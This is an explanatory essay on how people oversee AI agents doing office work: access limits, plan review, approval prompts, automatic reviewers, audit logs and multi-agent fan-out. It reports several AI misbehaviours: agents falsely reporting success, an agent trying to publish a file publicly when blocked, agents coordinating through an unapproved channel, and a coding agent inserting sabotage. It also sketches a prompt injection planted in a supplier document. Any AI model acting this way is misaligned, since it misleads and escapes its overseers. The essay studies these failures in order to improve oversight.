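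Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied more creative work. They randomly assigned 2,234 participants to work with either another person or an AI agent, and the teams made 11,024 advertisements. People who worked with an agent produced 50% more advertisements each, and independent judges rated the text more highly. Ju and Aral also ran advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times. However, the participants worked on an experimental platform, with no employer or client to answer to.

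The strategy system in *Beyond Black Boxes* shows how loosely people use the word "agentic". A randomised trial with 976 participants tested it in "copilot" mode, where it helps decision-makers develop their ideas. The trial measured participants' beliefs, their confidence and the quality of their theories, but not whether the system could complete an office task.

By contrast, an article for the World Economic Forum describes agents at a global company that investigate and resolve errors in supplier invoices themselves, and pass a case to a person when they can't resolve it. The researchers compared four models on the same 44 invoices, and the results suggested that the most capable model isn't necessarily the best choice. With so few invoices, a single mistake changes the accuracy by more than two percentage points. The test can help the company choose between models, but it doesn't show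 whether the agents do better than its accounts staff. The article also notes that controlled comparisons of agents are rare.

Researchers registered two trials at large firms in 2026. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026) planned to assign about 2,000 employees of one company to four groups. It compares agents that draw on employees' local knowledge, a centrally developed agent and Microsoft's standard Copilot. The main outcome is the quality of the work, which would fill an important gap. But participants do experimental tasks over 11 days in February, so the trial can't show what happens once the novelty wears off or colleagues have to rely on the work. The registration dates from the start of the trial and contains no results.

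Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026), in *Creating AI Coworkers*, are studying a consulting firm that has invited around 5,000 employees to create agents trained on their own knowledge. Half the teams can earn recognition and better chances of promotion for the agents they create. The main outcome is whether employees sign up, and the trial runs until July 2027. An employee who expects an agent to weaken their position has a reason to teach it badly or not at all, and the trial addresses this problem, which productivity studies usually leave out.

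## Overseeing an agent that works on its own

Suppose an account manager at a marketing agency tells an agent, "Prepare the March report for Hartley and send it to them." The agent has to find the client's sales figures, total them, write five pages with charts and email the result. Before it starts, the manager can limit what it can access and read its plan. While it works, she can answer its requests for permission, leave those decisions to an automatic reviewer, or interrupt it. Afterwards, she can read the log, check the report and undo changes. Each of these measures catches different mistakes and takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

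### Why a report is harder to check than a program

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people supervise agents, software is unusually easy to oversee because a programmer can run it, compare the new version with the old one and hold it back until it passes its tests. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take much more effort.

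If an agent counts sales tax as revenue in the Hartley report, no test fails, the totals still add up, and the pages look like last month's. The agents that ran a fictional company's business software almost always reported success, so an agent's message that the report is finished is weak evidence that the report is right.

Office work also includes actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If every job took 125 actions and ended with one email, 0.8% of actions would be irreversible, but every job would contain one. About half of the actions Claude classified were in software engineering, so the share may also be different in office work.

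### Limiting access

For this job, the agent needs access only to the Hartley folder and the agency's report template. If it can't open the other clients' folders or the payroll system, it can't leak their contents, however badly it misreads the request. Access limits don't stop it from using a wrong figure from the Hartley folder.

Setting the limits takes attention at the start and again whenever a job needs something new, which is why Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a research agent from Microsoft with several such limits. Its browser runs in a sealed container, separate from the user's own browser, so it has none of the user's saved logins. If Hartley's figures are behind a password, the manager has to log in for the agent. The user can also list the websites the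 agent may visit, and the agent must ask before going anywhere else.

The most useful limit here is probably to let the agent draft emails but have the manager send them, since sending is the only step that can't be undone.

### Reviewing the plan

Before starting, the agent might propose to total the March sales, compare them with February's and send the report to the address on the last invoice. The manager knows that Hartley sells garden furniture, so March of the previous year would be a better comparison, and that the invoice address belongs to the accounts department. Correcting both takes a minute, and the agent has no work to redo. But the manager can't learn from the plan that two sales files contain conflicting figures if the agent hasn't opened them.

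In Magentic-UI, the plan is a list of steps in ordinary language that the user can edit and must accept before work starts. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system, and seven edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. The researchers also tested the system with a simulated user that had instructions for each task and could comment on plans and answer questions. The success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. However, the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, so better plans and answers to questions don't account for the whole gain.

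People seem to examine plans more closely than requests to take a single action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of its permission requests. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because people may send back a sound plan to improve it. Users also see a plan once, while they are still thinking about the job, whereas permission requests keep interrupting whatever they do next.

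### Approval prompts and habit

An approval prompt requires the person to allow an action before the agent takes it. This can stop a mistake if the person recognises it. Magentic-UI tries to request approval only when it matters. It never does so for harmless actions such as scrolling, and always does so for actions its developers have marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file. Clicking a button could be harmless or irreversible, so a language model decides whether the click needs approval.

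Even so, the 12 users disagreed about how many prompts they wanted. Several wanted one before a payment, but six saw no need for one when the agent added an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted to reply with an instruction instead of just yes or no. In the Hartley job, the important prompt shows the email, its attachment and the recipient, and the manager's best reply might be "Yes, but copy in the sales director."

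Asking for approval more often would make an agent safer if people read every prompt. Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or changing files, and users approved 93% of its prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its August 2026 figures. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Testing whether people read the prompts requires including a harmful request and seeing whether they reject it.

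Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being assessed, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

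The testers risked none of their own files, so people may be more careful in real work. Most office workers would also find an email easier to judge than a shell command. And Anthropic published the experiment in support of a setting that removes most prompts. But even if people caught dangerous commands three times as often in real work, they would still approve more than half of them.

An extra prompt therefore improves safety only if it covers a harmful action that would otherwise go ahead unseen. A prompt about opening a spreadsheet mostly gets the manager used to clicking "Allow" before the email comes up. Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them.

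### Automatic review of actions

The harness can send actions to another model for approval instead of to the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, some routine actions run unchecked, and a reviewing model checks the rest against rules and the user's request. If it blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness returns approval decisions to the user.

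Automatic review takes very little of the person's attention, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. In an earlier test, it caught 83% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the employees' ordinary work.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The instruction "Send it to them" could cause the same error, because it shows that the manager wanted an email sent, but not whether she would still want it sent if half the March figures were missing.

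The reviewer also can't judge the report itself, so it would not notice a wrong revenue figure. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because they could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the contents of the files the agent reads, because they could contain hostile text. It is better at noticing where information is going. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the reviewer stopped it.

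Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, Claude had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. People chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the reviewer may not have caused the difference.

In late October 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, but its published test results all concern Claude Code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

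Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form. The cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

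### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to read. The Hartley folder might contain a supplier's document with a line telling AI assistants to email the whole folder to an outside address. A person would find this odd and ignore it. The model receives the manager's request and the supplier's document as text in the same context, so it can mistake the line in the document for part of the request.

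Current defences work in layers. The harness can scan incoming text and add a warning if part of it looks like an attempt to take over the agent. A reviewer that never sees the document can still detect that the manager didn't ask for the folder to be sent anywhere. Limiting the agent's access reduces what an attack can reach, and an approval prompt before sending gives the manager a last chance to stop the attack.

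Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test these defences in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's own automatic review and 19.03% without it. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts against the Claude models succeeded, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves rather than the reviewer.

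A result of zero doesn't mean an agent is immune. The test used only 72 distinct attacks, and a real attacker can change an attack that fails. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions. The comparison may have changed, because OpenAI has released a newer version of its reviewer.

Reviewing actions also helps little when an injection changes only what the agent writes. If hidden text led the agent to describe a supplier's delays as minor, it would still read the same files and email the same people, so only someone who knew about the delays would notice.

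### Interrupting when needed

A good alternative explanation for the evidence of habitual approval is that experienced users have stopped checking every step because they now watch the work and step in when needed. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let every action go ahead automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Someone who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request.

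The reasons for interrupting only partly support this reply. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns. The study doesn't show how many mistakes people missed or whether they stepped in before any harm occurred. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more attentive from the start, or may take on harder projects.

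Fewer interruptions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how well people supervise.

Watching works best when the agent's mistakes are visible and the job is short. The manager could see the agent open a similarly named client's folder, and in Magentic-UI she could pause it, take over the browser and hand control back. She would be less likely to catch a faulty script that ran in a second. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but in OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 averaged nearly two hours per task. Nobody is likely to watch for that long, especially with other agents to supervise. One Magentic-UI user said watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

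An agent that stops to ask questions needs less watching. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. But asking catches only the problems that the agent notices. Human involvement of any kind also seems lower on harder work. In Anthropic's data on its customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

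### The trail of a script and the trail of a screen

A log can help the manager find out what the agent did while she was away. How useful it is depends on whether the agent used code or the screen. Suppose Hartley had 2,000 orders in March. If the agent totalled them with a script, one line contains the rule:

`orders.loc[orders["status"] == "paid", "amount"].sum()`

Someone who can read this line will see that the total leaves out unpaid orders and that the same rule applied to all 2,000. They can rerun it on the same file and get the same answer, or remove the condition to see how much the total changes.

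If the agent used the graphical interface, one screenshot might show a filter menu with "Paid" ticked, and another might show the total. Most office workers could read these screenshots, but they would first have to find them in what could be a long record. An expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 took almost 500 steps. Repeating the agent's clicks is also less reliable than rerunning a script.

Of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI, three checked its code and about twice as many used the screenshots. One participant found that code could be overwhelming for people without a computer science background. For office work, a good audit trail would therefore include the script and a readable record of its effects, such as how many orders it counted and excluded.

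A log may also be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries through Magentic-UI. The log listed all three items as added, and the user believed it, but the cart contained only two. In the Hartley job, the manager should check the "Sent" folder to see which version of the report went out, and to whom.

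### Checking the finished report

The pizza order comes from the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 people from a large technology firm. In that study, people could correct the agent while it worked, but many of the final results were still wrong. Ordering the pizza failed in one of nine attempts and listing tuna recipes in five of ten. Working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes failed in ten of twelve. In six of those attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

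In the second study, people judged an agent's finished work. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A manager could easily make the same mistake with a report that follows sensible steps but uses an old price list.

The third study tested a display designed to make errors easier to find. It listed the answer's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and set out the agent's assumptions. Each item linked to the evidence in the log. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the original one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows are derived from the published averages.

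| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster, but they caught no more errors, and they were more confident in their wrong answers. The tick marks may have contributed, because the display ticked any requirement that the agent's log listed as met, even if the log was wrong. With only 24 wrong answers per display, the study could have missed a modest benefit. But the participants knew they were looking for errors, and several said they wouldn't check as carefully in everyday work.

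The manager would do better to check the report against its sources than to read the agent's account of its work. She could compare the revenue total with the accounting system and open the attachment as the client will see it. However, people in the third study spent nearly four minutes on each answer, and at that rate checking every figure in a report with 40 of them would take more than two and a half hours. If the agency sends such reports every month, it could have a program compare the totals automatically, much as programmers use tests to check code. Someone would still have to judge whether the report answers the client's questions.

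### Undoing changes

If the agent damages a spreadsheet, the manager can restore an earlier copy if there is one. Copying the Hartley folder before the agent starts takes a few seconds and makes most mistakes inside it recoverable, if someone notices them. Four of the Magentic-UI users wanted to return to the step where something had gone wrong, change it and let the agent continue from there. That is harder than restoring a file because later steps may have changed other systems too.

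Once the email has gone, the manager can send a correction, but the client may already have acted on the wrong figure. A mistaken payment may be recoverable only if the recipient or the bank cooperates. So the best time to check the agent's work carefully is just before it leaves the agency.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who works much this way. He runs all his own coding in auto mode, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. The account manager could likewise let the agent collect the figures and draft the report without interruption, then open the attachment, check the main numbers and press "Send" herself.

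## Supervising several agents at once

While one agent prepares the Hartley report, the account manager could start another to look for an event venue and a third to file her expenses. These tasks are unrelated, so the main limit is her attention. She could also split the Hartley report, with one agent totalling the sales, another drawing the charts and a third writing the text, but these agents would depend on each other's work and could interfere with it. Or she could have an agent check the finished report before she reads it, which helps only if it notices faults missed by whichever agent produced the report.

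### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers studied a similar problem two decades ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the "fan-out". It depends on how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level (N), and how much attention it then needs (I). Each robot takes up a share I/(N + I) of the person's time, and the fan-out is the inverse of that share:

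fan-out = (N + I)/I = N/I + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the "plus one" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. While one robot works alone, the person has time to attend to N/I others, so counting the first robot, the total is N/I + 1.

Suppose each of the manager's agents can work unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of her attention. The formula gives 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. She spends 5 minutes on each in turn, and when she finishes with the fifth, the first has been working alone for 20 minutes and needs her again, so she never gets a break.

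The formula applies to identical robots doing independent tasks. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can be left alone for as long as the person needs to attend to the others. If a research agent needs 15 minutes of checking and an agent drafting emails can work alone for only 8 minutes, the manager can't keep both working. An agent that stops and waits for her only sits idle for a while, but one that carries on with a wrong assumption may produce work that she has to throw away.

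It is also hard to tell when an agent's unattended time has run out. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end. An agent that writes page after page from last year's price list also seems to be making progress, and its status is still "running".

### Longer checks, switching and queues

Five agents is an upper bound. These examples show how quickly the number one person can supervise falls as each agent needs more attention. Every example assumes 20 minutes of unattended work.

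| Attention needed each time | N/I + 1 | Whole agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5 minutes, plus 2 to recall the task | 3.9 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 3.0 | 3 |
| 20 minutes | 2.0 | 2 |

Proper checking can easily take 20 minutes, and going through every figure in a long report would take much longer.

The time needed to recall a task also grows with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich think that regaining context is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Suppose each additional agent adds half a minute to each five-minute check, because the manager has more to keep straight. With four agents, attending to the other three takes 19.5 minutes, which just fits, but with five, attending to the other four takes 28 minutes, which is too long.

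The formula also assumes that the agents need attention one after another. If all five stop at once, the last one waits 20 minutes for the manager. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) criticise the one-after-another assumption in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* and point out that the formula leaves out false alarms.

A standard queueing model shows the effect of less extreme timing. Suppose the working and attention times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 20 and 5 minutes. With perfect timing, four of the five agents would always be working while the manager attended to the other. In the model, an average of only 3.2 are working, and about one is waiting for her. A sixth agent would raise the average number working only to about 3.5.

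### How many agents people run

In their study of Codex records, Johnston and colleagues also counted how many agents each person had running at once. They counted tasks in separate conversations that overlapped for at least 30 seconds during the week before 11 June 2026.

That week, 67.4% of Codex users in organisations outside OpenAI and 63.9% of those with personal accounts never ran overlapping tasks. Most of the others ran at most two at once. At OpenAI, only 10.7% never overlapped tasks, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

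These are peaks, so someone who ran five agents together for half a minute counts the same as someone who did it all week. Total running time is a better measure of how much work people delegated. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Staff at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running day and night. The total includes pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses, so it somewhat overstates the time agents spent working.

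In the fan-out example, 71 hours of agent work a day would require almost 18 hours of attention, at 5 minutes for every 20 minutes of agent work. To supervise it all in an eight-hour day, the person would have to cover about 44 minutes of agent work in every 5 minutes. This may be reasonable for long computations that a program can check, but for client reports it probably means that nobody reads most of the work.

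The records don't show which of these happened. Johnston and colleagues describe heavy users as people who delegate, monitor, review and coordinate several streams of work, but the records of overlapping tasks show only that the agents were active. Under the formula, a person can also supervise more agents by checking each one less carefully. For example, the same manager could run 21 agents by giving each of them one minute of attention instead of five.

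### What people miss when they supervise several agents

The most direct evidence comes from programming. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Three sessions was the most common number. They usually started extra sessions to avoid waiting for an agent to finish, but then had to spend that time answering the other agents' questions and redirecting them.

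All 14 described the burden of coordinating and monitoring several agents. One couldn't remember what they had told the agent in another window. Another missed alerts while absorbed in one session and found the work more tiring. People most consistently missed the events that most needed an immediate response, such as errors and requests for clarification, so an agent might wait for an answer until its user happened to look.

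The fan-out formula can also estimate how much attention each agent needs from the number a person can manage. If that number is at most three, each agent needs about 10 minutes of attention for every 20 it works alone. This is only a rough guide, since people may stop at three for other reasons, such as the size of their screens.

Long and colleagues then built a display that shows each task as a card under "Done", "Running Now" or "Next", with a one-line summary of what the agent is doing. A card turns yellow and blinks when its agent has a question. The system also looks for tasks that depend on each other or change the same file, and suggests an order for them.

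Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tested the display. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs with it and 20 minutes for six similar jobs without it. The ratings in the table are on a scale of 1 to 7.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Jobs completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
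| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first two rows show a real gain in speed, with 63% more jobs completed per minute. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. When asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose the display and three chose working without it. One person was less inclined to inspect the work closely when the display showed a plan to work through, and another admitted thinking less hard.

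The display seems to have reduced the time spent finding out which agent needed help, but not the time needed to judge its work. The experiment could hardly measure the latter, because nobody had to review code or merge changes. The researchers only checked lightly that each completed job had corresponding code. An office manager with a similar display might notice sooner that three reports were ready, but would still have to read them.

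There is less evidence from other kinds of work. Long and colleagues cite a six-week trial in which running three research agents together made oversight more burdensome and gave users more information than they could manage. They also cite trials of an event-organising system in which help with monitoring the agents saved time and made reviewing easier.

Other programming studies suggest what may go wrong, although they didn't look at parallel agents specifically. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with one agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defect. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a fault but misread it. Dividing attention among several agents would probably make this worse.

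*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely. People seem to give more attention to the finished product than to what the agent does along the way. An office worker might likewise proofread every report but not notice which folders the agent had opened.

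Reviewing the output can become exhausting. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that the volume of AI-assisted changes led to fatigue and shallow or missed reviews. An agent that produces reports faster than a manager can read them could have the same effect.

Running several tasks in a single conversation is a poor alternative to supervising several agents. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding agents that had to leave a programming task unfinished, work on others and then return to it. All seven completed fewer of these tasks, at higher cost, than when they worked without interruption. Giving the agents a short summary of each task and only the relevant history helped, but a separate session for each task is simpler.

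### When agents share a task

The fan-out formula doesn't apply to agents that depend on each other. Suppose two agents open the same Hartley workbook at 10:00. One corrects the March revenue and saves the file at 10:05. The other, still using the 10:00 copy, adds a chart and saves at 10:07. If the software overwrites the file, the correction is lost without an error message.

Programmers can give each agent its own copy of a project, and version-control software shows where the copies differ when someone combines them. Even so, 14 of the 16 developers in Long and colleagues' experiment had previously dealt with overlapping or conflicting edits. One developer they interviewed found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. Combining two versions of a workbook or slide deck is often harder than combining code, because the files don't divide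 neatly into lines of text.

The simplest remedy is to let only one agent change a given file. The agent totalling Hartley's sales can save its results in a separate file, which the agent writing the report can read but not change. The report-writing agent also has to wait for the totals, so adding a third or fourth agent may not finish the job any sooner. Olsen and Goodrich make the same point with an example in which two robots have two targets and additional robots have nothing useful to do.

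Agents working in separate files can still define terms differently. One agent might include sales tax in revenue while another leaves it out of the chart. Both files open normally, and each looks right on its own. *Level Up!* describes a similar problem in code, where several interdependent changes were under review at the same time, so it was impossible to know what would happen when they were merged. Agents need a shared definition of terms like revenue before they start, and someone should check the combined result.

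A shared definition can also spread an error. If the manager uses one skill to prepare reports for 12 clients and the skill defines revenue wrongly, all 12 reports will be wrong. She may even find their agreement reassuring. Adding agents wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would all follow the same instruction.

Isolating agents also has a drawback. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025), a paper on finding security faults in device software, argues that agents working in parallel without coordination cover more ground but often lose long chains of reasoning. If three agents each read a different folder for the Hartley report, all three might miss that a refund in one folder cancels a sale in another. Agents can also fail to stay isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes OpenAI agents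 that were supposed to work separately but coordinated through an unapproved channel.

### Agents that review other agents

A reviewing agent could compare the Hartley report with the sales files and send it back if the totals were wrong. This takes little of the manager's time, and the reviewer never gets tired. But a reviewer that resembles the author may make the same mistakes.

Suppose 10 out of 100 reports contain a serious fault and a reviewing agent catches 80% of the faulty ones, so two get through. If a second reviewer catches 80% of what the first one misses, regardless of why it was missed, an average of 0.4 faulty reports get through. But if the two remaining reports count sales tax as revenue and both reviewers accept that as correct, the second reviewer catches neither. Each reviewer could have an 80% success rate alone in either case, so that rate doesn't show how much a second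 reviewer adds.

Similarly, the AI judge that passed too many freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index couldn't reliably inspect 3D models, which GPT-5.5 was also bad at making.

A reviewing agent that does more work doesn't necessarily find more problems. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined agents reviewing 465 code changes written by other agents. When the code was harder to maintain, the reviewers took more steps and generated more text but reported about the same number of problems. The study doesn't establish how many problems they missed, so the length of a review is poor evidence of its thoroughness.

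The manager can make shared mistakes less likely by giving the reviewer a different method, such as recalculating the total from the original orders before it sees the report. Using a model from another company may also help, although two models can still misread the same ambiguous instruction. For that one figure, a small program that compares the total with the accounting system is even better, because it doesn't have to interpret anything.

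The person also has to act on the reviewer's warnings. Long and colleagues summarise an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code. Warnings helped, but a manager with several reports waiting could easily dismiss a correct one.

### Choosing what to check

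If the manager can't read everything, she has to decide what to read. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a guard watching security cameras. The guard can look at each camera in turn, but a quick intruder may pass one camera while the screen shows another. Choosing from a display of all the cameras is more flexible but takes more effort. Software can bring up the camera with the most movement, which takes the guard almost no effort, but on a windy night it will keep showing trees moving in the wind.

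A display that highlights agents in need of help will draw the supervisor's attention to those that ask many questions, while an agent that has guessed the wrong client address without asking keeps running. The damage an agent could do is therefore a better guide to where the supervisor should look than how much help it requests.

Three methods of selection suit different problems:

| Method | Best at finding | Likely to miss |
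|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A mistake repeated in many tasks | A rare mistake |
| Review by risk | Mistakes in payments, client emails and other sensitive work | Harm from a task that looked routine |
| Automatic review | Clear violations of rules, in every task | Mistakes that the reviewer shares with the author |

Suppose the agents produce 50 reports and the manager reads 10 at random. If all 50 use the wrong definition of revenue, the first one she reads can reveal it. If five contain a fault, she has a 69% chance of reading at least one faulty report. If only one does, the chance is 20%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to test a new skill, but it would probably miss a single disastrous email.

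A person supervising several agents should choose which of their reports to read based on risk. If five of 50 reports go to clients and the rest are for internal use, she can read all five and skip most of the others. This works only if she knows where the reports will end up. A colleague might forward an internal report to a client, or base a payment on it.

Automatic review can cover all 50 reports, and the manager can then check a sample to see how well the reviewer works. She would read some of the reports it approved as well as those it flagged, because any faults it missed are in the approved ones. The sample has to be fairly large to prove much. If she reads 20 approved reports and finds no faults, up to about 14% of the approved reports could still plausibly be faulty. Reading those 20 would take her 80 minutes at four minutes each, so she might do this whenever the skill or the model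 changes and rely on review by risk in between.
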